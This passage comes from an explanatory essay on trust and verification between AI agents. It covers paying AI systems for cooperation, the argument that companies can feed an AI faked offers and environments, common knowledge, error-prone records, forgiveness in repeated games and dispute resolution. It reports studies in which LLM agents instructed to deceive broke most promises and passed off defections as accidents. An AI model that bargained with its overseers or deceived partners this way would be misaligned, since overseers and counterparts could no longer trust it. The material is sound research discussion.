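The system then has to trust a few individuals and ordinary contract law, but not the company. Naming several people makes it less likely to lose everything. If each of four people independently has a 20% chance of breaking their word, the chance that all four do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The expected payment is still 80% of the amount promised, and the protection disappears if something affects all of them at once, such as a law that forbids such payments.

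In the discussion that followed, one critic feared that the scheme would make prominent researchers feel obliged to an AI system and give it a new way to manipulate people. Another commenter opposed any payment until society can reliably detect dangerous AI systems. Nardo agrees that AI systems should not control large resources before then. Nardo now thinks that most of the credibility will come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, rather than from legal or cryptographic devices.

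### Whoever runs the AI controls what it sees

Both approaches face an objection set out in *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*. A company that runs an AI system can show it forged contracts, and can train it on invented reports of promises kept. The argument has four premises:

1. For every honest offer, there is a deceptive one that the AI system cannot tell apart from it.
2. The system therefore behaves the same way in response to both.
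3. The deceptive offer costs less, because the company never pays.
4. If two offers produce the same behaviour, a rational company chooses the cheaper one.

Therefore, a rational company never makes an honest offer. An AI system that can follow this reasoning will not believe any offer, so even deceptive offers fail.

If the first premise holds, neither programs nor contracts help. The company could show the system one program and run another, or forge the signatures of everyone the system trusts. Cryptography does not easily solve this either. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI* suggests that a company could mark its sincere statements with special tags and promise never to lie between them, with a few stated exceptions. To stop others from misusing the tags, it could keep their exact text secret and publish only the hash. But a language model would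 need an external tool to compute the hash reliably, and the company could fake the tool's output.

Commenters dispute the argument's first and last premises. They argue that convincing forgeries take work and that models are good at noticing details that do not fit. They also argue that a company has a reason to be honest in a long series of deals, because later AI systems may learn that it broke its word and refuse to deal with it. That reason is weaker if the series ends with a single very large deal.

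The more false offers a company makes, the less a genuine offer is worth to an AI system that cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose a company makes 1,000 false offers, as experiments, for every genuine one. If the system cannot recognise any of the false ones, the chance that a given offer is genuine is 1 in 1,001. If it recognises 99% of them, ten remain for each genuine offer, so the chance rises to 1 in 11 and the payment has to be worth more than eleven times what the system gives up by accepting. The chance would also be 1 in 11 if the company made only ten false offers for each genuine one and the system recognised none of them. Forethought's draft therefore lets a company keep testing its models in invented situations but restricts false offers of cooperation, especially to models that do not know the policy.

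Nardo concedes that a faked environment is a big problem with no clever solution, but expects its seriousness to depend on how the company uses the AI system. If every message passes through filters that paraphrase and edit it, the company controls nearly everything the system could use as evidence. If the system works freely on the internet, the company would have to fake far more, such as a video call with a trusted person instead of an email. That freedom would also make the system harder for people to monitor, so Nardo would decide how much to allow based mainly on safety and usefulness, giving little weight to making promises more believable.

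## Lost messages, missing records and false entries

Agents can distrust each other even when nobody lies and every device works as designed. Networks drop messages, records contain mistakes, and agreements fail to cover situations that later arise. Signatures help little with these problems, because a lost message leaves the recipient nothing to check and a mistaken entry can carry a valid signature.

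### Two agencies that both want to be sure

Suppose two travel agencies want to charter a plane together. Each has to send the charter company 10,000 euros by Friday. If both pay, both profit, but an agency that pays alone loses its money. Their agents, A and B, can exchange as many messages as they like, but the network sometimes loses one. Neither will pay unless it is certain that the other will too.

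Suppose A proposes a deal and B agrees. A won't pay unless it receives B's reply, and B does not know whether the reply arrived, so A sends a confirmation. B won't pay unless it receives that confirmation, and now A does not know whether it arrived. If B confirms in turn, B is again unsure whether its message arrived.

The computer scientist Jim Gray described this problem in 1978, using two generals who must attack together and whose messengers the enemy may capture. No procedure solves it, however many messages the two sides exchange:

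1. Suppose that some procedure guarantees that either both agents pay or neither does, and that in some cases both pay. Among those cases, pick the one in which the fewest messages arrive.
2. At least one message arrives in that case, because otherwise B would never have heard of the plan.
3. Now suppose that the last of these messages gets lost, along with any later ones. Its sender cannot tell the difference, so it still pays.
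4. Because of the guarantee, the other agent pays too.
5. Both agents have now paid after fewer messages than the smallest number that was supposed to be enough, which is a contradiction.

So the only way to guarantee that neither agency ever pays alone is for neither to pay at all.

### Why confirmations never settle the matter

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains this result in terms of what the agents know about each other's knowledge. Each message adds at most one level of such knowledge. When A's proposal arrives, B knows about the plan. When B's reply arrives, A knows that B knows. When A's confirmation arrives, B knows that A knows that B knows.

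Write E*φ* for "everyone in the group knows *φ*", E²*φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*", and so on. A fact is common knowledge if every level holds:

C*φ* = E*φ* ∧ E²*φ* ∧ E³*φ* ∧ …

Halpern and Moses proved that two parties can be sure of acting together only if their joint action is common knowledge when they act. However, according to their theorem as stated in *Common knowledge revisited*, communication over a network that may lose messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not be common knowledge without it. Even if a network loses nothing, the arrival of a message can never become common knowledge if delays have no upper limit, according to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*.

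A public announcement lets each listener know that the others have heard it too. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes the first time. This reasoning would have failed if the father had told each child privately, because neither would have known what the other had heard.

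A blockchain is like a public announcement, except that its readers do not all see a new entry at the same time. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017) compares a blockchain with a contract that takes effect at noon if all signatures arrive by 11:30. If everyone shares a clock, and it is common knowledge that messages take at most five minutes, then at noon it is common knowledge that the contract is in force.

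A blockchain provides a weaker guarantee. Once an entry is far enough back in one honest participant's copy, all honest participants will, within a fixed time, know about the entry, know that all of them will know about it within a fixed time, and so on. Bitcoin's method provides this only with high probability. This is enough for two agencies that need to act within an hour of each other, but not if they must act at the same instant.

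### Deadlines, retries and defaults

The agencies can still charter their plane if each is willing to send its money before it is certain that the other will. Each sends its 10,000 euros to an escrow agent or a smart contract, which pays the charter company if it holds both sums by Friday at 18:00 and otherwise returns whatever it has received. Neither agency ends up paying alone, even if one payment is lost or the two learn the result at different times.

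An ordinary sale needs only a rule about whose record counts. Suppose an airline's quote lapses at 18:00 unless the airline has received an acceptance. The agency's agent accepts at 17:50, gets no reply and sends the acceptance again. If the network loses one message in 100, independently each time, the chance that three attempts all fail is one in a million.

But the first acceptance may have arrived and only the airline's reply got lost, so a second acceptance could buy a second ticket. Every attempt should carry the same order number so that the airline can treat repeats as one order. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests agent systems by deliberately introducing faults, including timed-out requests between agents and retries that repeat the same tool call.

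A default also determines who bears the loss when a message does not get through. If an acceptance counts only on arrival, the agency bears the risk. If it counts from the moment of sending, as English law has long provided for acceptances by post, the airline may sell the seat to someone else without knowing that the agency has already accepted its offer. Either rule can work if both sides know it in advance.

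Retries and defaults help only if an agent notices that something is missing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to study by waiting for them, so researchers introduce them deliberately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind with 29,000 runs, in which 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. Flat groups of agents still completed 53% of their tasks because information could take another path, while groups arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

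The flight booking is a chain from the user's agent through the agency's agent to the airline's. The experiment suggests that an easy improvement would be for the airline to send its confirmation to both the user's agent and the agency.

### When most accusations are wrong

Suppose that 2% of deals involve cheating, and that a public record misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 3% of honest deals. That sounds like a fairly accurate record. For 10,000 deals, it gives these results:

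| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 474 flagged deals, or 38%, involved cheating. Honest deals are so much more common that the 3% flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of dishonest deals flagged correctly. A clean entry is much more informative, since only 20 of the 9,526 clean deals, about 0.2%, involved cheating.

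In general, if a share *b* of deals involve cheating, and the record flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of honest deals, the chance that a flag is correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If cheating became ten times rarer and the record's error rates stayed the same, only 6% of flags would be correct. A single flag is therefore weaker evidence of cheating in a more honest market.

This matters most when a program punishes automatically. Suppose a smart contract takes a 60-euro deposit after every flag. The contract will punish more honest agents than cheats, but the rule may still be reasonable. A cheat loses the deposit 90% of the time and an honest agent 3% of the time, so cheating costs 52.20 euros more than honesty on average. An honest agent loses an average of 1.80 euros per deal, which it can afford if it earns 30 euros from each.

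If a single flag instead excludes an agent from the market, an honest agent gets its first flag after 33 deals on average and has only a 5% chance of completing 100 without one. Counting flags works better. An honest agent averages three in 100 deals, while one that cheats in a tenth of its deals averages about 12. A rule that excludes agents with eight or more flags in 100 deals would exclude 91% of these cheats and only 1% of honest agents.

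These figures assume that errors are independent. If an airline's reporting system fails for an afternoon, an honest agency could get eight flags in an hour. If a second check has the same error rates but uses separate evidence, both checks will flag 162 dishonest deals and about nine honest ones, so 95% of double flags will be correct. The second check adds nothing if it reads the same faulty database as the first.

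A missing entry is different from a clean one. Suppose 200 of 10,000 deals are dishonest, and half of those have no entry because cheats avoid the record, while 5% of the honest deals lack one by accident. Then 100 dishonest deals and 490 honest ones have no entry, so a deal without an entry has a 17% chance of being dishonest, compared with 2% for all deals. A buyer's agent would be making a serious mistake if it treated "no complaints found" as a good sign when the entry is missing.

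### Forgiving mistakes in repeated dealings

Agents that deal with each other regularly also have to decide how to respond to a bad entry. Suppose the two agencies from the Prisoner's Dilemma exchange lists of cancelled seats every day, with the same payoffs as before. Suppose also that the shared record wrongly shows each agent as withholding its list on 1% of days.

If neither agent ever forgives, cooperation lasts 100 days only when all 200 entries are correct. The chance of that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

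This rule, known as Grim Trigger, can do badly even without errors. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments around 1980 for programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) reports that Grim Trigger came seventh of 14 entries in the first and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it did worse than all 38 other programs that never defected first. Some opponents defected occasionally to test the response, and Grim Trigger then defected for the rest of the game.

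Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, won both tournaments, but it too handles errors badly. If the record wrongly shows A withholding its list on Monday, B withholds on Tuesday, A on Wednesday, and so on. Each then alternates between earning 3 and 0, averaging 1.5 a day instead of 2. A second wrong entry can make both withhold on the same day, after which neither shares again.

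Two changes to tit for tat address this:

- **Generosity.** The agent ignores some defections at random. If it ignores a third of them, a wrong entry leads to two retaliations on average before the quarrel ends.
- **Contrition.** An agent that sees itself recorded as defecting accepts the retaliation and goes on cooperating. The quarrel ends after one retaliation.

A contrite agent has to know about the entry that provoked the other side. If B privately misjudged A, B's retaliation would look to A like an unprovoked defection. A shared record lets A read the wrong entry about itself and understand why B retaliated.

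Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested generous and contrite versions of tit for tat in tournaments with random errors. The generous version was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to errors. When they had, the contrite version did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without letting others exploit it. Pavlov, a rule that repeats its last choice after a good result and switches after a bad one, did not do well across different conditions.

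Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the surviving programs and flipped 1% of their moves. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. The winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average. This only shows which of the 63 original programs coped best with the errors, so it doesn't establish that toughness is the best response to them. As Knight and colleagues point out, many of the programmers would probably have built in some forgiveness if they had known about the errors.

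### What forgiveness costs

Cheats can exploit a forgiving agent. If a generous agent ignores a share *g* of defections, a partner that always withholds its list averages 1 + 2*g* points. A defecting program that the other side misreads with probability *g* averages the same, so *g* again has to stay below one half. Even below that limit, forgiveness lowers the generous agent's score against a constant cheat. At *g* = 1/3, the cheat averages 1.67 points and the generous agent 0.67, less than the 1 point it would get by always withholding its own list.

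*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) found two stable types among the language models it tested. One type usually started defecting after a betrayal. The other kept trying to cooperate despite repeated exploitation, which gave defectors much higher payoffs.

If an agent can explain an error, its partner should have less need to forgive defections blindly, but a cheat can offer the same explanation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had agents based on the open model Gemma 3 play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma while the software flipped 10% of their choices. When agents with no special instructions about honesty could send each other messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Agents told to deceive used messages to promise cooperation or to pass off a defection as an accident,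 and they broke 84% of their promises.

In the two-player game, a partner could refuse to cooperate with the liar. That was harder in a four-player game in which everyone shared the benefit of some players' work. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with messages.

Compensation ought to be more convincing than an excuse because the agent offering it gives something up. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running on the same model how a previous round had supposedly gone, let them apologise and offer compensation, and then recorded their next choice. When only one agent had defected and it offered compensation with its apology, both agents then cooperated if they ran on GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not if they ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. In the version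 without compensation, Mistral Large 3 apologised even after being the victim, then defected even when its opponent cooperated.

Each trial ended after the next choice, so the experiment cannot show whether compensation repairs a longer relationship. It suggests that an agent should judge a partner mainly by what it does after apologising. An agent can also compare a partner's entries with the record's known error rate. If the record is wrong on 1% of days, one wrong entry in 100 daily entries is expected, but ten are very unlikely to be accidents.

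### Cases that nobody foresaw

Some disputes remain even when every message arrives and every entry is correct. Suppose a smart contract pays an agency once an airline issues an economy ticket to Vienna. The airline then moves the flight from 09:00 to 21:00, or lands it in Bratislava and provides a bus for the drive of about an hour to Vienna. The contract does not specify whether the agency has still delivered what it promised.

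Its authors could add a rule for delays of more than three hours, and another for changes of airport. But the next dispute may be about something else, and every extra rule is another place for a bug. Long tasks make such gaps more likely. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention procurement agents that manage orders for days or weeks while policies and permissions change. Economists call agreements that leave some cases open incomplete contracts, and in practice nearly all contracts are incomplete. Someone has to interpret them, and the parties can agree beforehand on how:

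| Method | How it helps | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute period | Holds back a payment or penalty so that someone can object | Money stays locked up | Nobody notices the problem in time |
| Human arbitration | A person reads the evidence and decides | Fees and delay | The sum is small or the evidence is missing |
| Appended correction | A new entry says that an earlier one was wrong | Readers have to look for corrections | Someone has already acted on the error |
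| Insurance | Spreads the cost of errors over many deals | Premiums | One fault causes many claims at once |

**Dispute periods** are often cheap. Holding 260 euros for a week costs about 50 cents at 10% annual interest. Choosing when the period should start is harder. A week after the booking is long enough to notice a business-class ticket, but not a cancellation three months later, so the contract could hold back part of the payment until the day of travel. The contract also needs to state what happens if nobody objects. If the money goes to the agency unless the user's agent objects, the agent should ask for a receipt for its objection and resend it if no receipt arrives.

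**Human arbitration** can deal with a bus from Bratislava, because an arbitrator can ask what the parties would reasonably have expected, but it is too expensive to use for every dispute. If an arbitrator charges 40 euros per case, reviewing all 474 flags in the earlier example would cost 18,960 euros. That is more than the 17,640 euros that honest agents lose when the contract wrongly takes their 60-euro deposits. With deposits of 600 euros, those losses would be ten times as large, and the reviews would be worth their cost.

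For smaller sums, the arbitrator can hear only the cases that an agent contests, and the loser can pay the fee, which discourages cheats from contesting correct flags. A smart contract can also let the arbitrator only pay the agency or refund the user. The arbitrator then cannot keep the money, though either party could still offer a bribe.

**Appended corrections** are the only way to fix an error in a record that nobody can change. Suppose entry 4,102 states that an agency failed to deliver a ticket, and an arbitrator later finds that the airline's reporting system was down. The arbitrator then signs entry 4,977, which states that entry 4,102 is wrong. The old entry stays in the log, and its inclusion proof remains valid because the proof shows only that someone made the entry. A buyer's agent that receives the old entry and its proof, but not the correction, will still count the failure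 against the agency.

To prevent this, the log's operator can publish a signed list of corrected entries, and buyers' agents can ignore any accusation they have not checked against a recent version of that list. An agency could clear its own name if it were allowed to correct entries about itself, so a correction should require the signature of the original reporter or an arbitrator.

Even a correction that everyone reads does not bring back customers who have gone elsewhere, or a deposit that the contract has already paid out. Contracts that punish automatically should therefore wait until the dispute period is over. Keeping the wrong entry does make it easy to identify a reporter whose entries often need correcting. If people could delete entries, a dishonest agency might also remove accurate complaints.

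**Insurance** is useful when finding out what happened would cost more than the loss. An honest agency that loses an average of 1.80 euros per deal to false flags might pay an insurer 2.50 euros per deal to cover them. This mostly benefits small agencies, for which a few false flags could use up a month's profit. But an agency with full cover has less reason to keep good records or contest false flags, so insurers usually leave part of each loss with the customer.

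An insurer also has to prepare for many claims at once. If a fault in one airline's reporting system wrongly flags 1,000 deals in a day, the claims come to 60,000 euros, as much as the expected losses from more than 33,000 ordinary deals. The policy also has to exclude deliberate cheating, or cheats would insure themselves against their own penalties. For large claims, the insurer therefore needs an arbitrator to find out who cheated.
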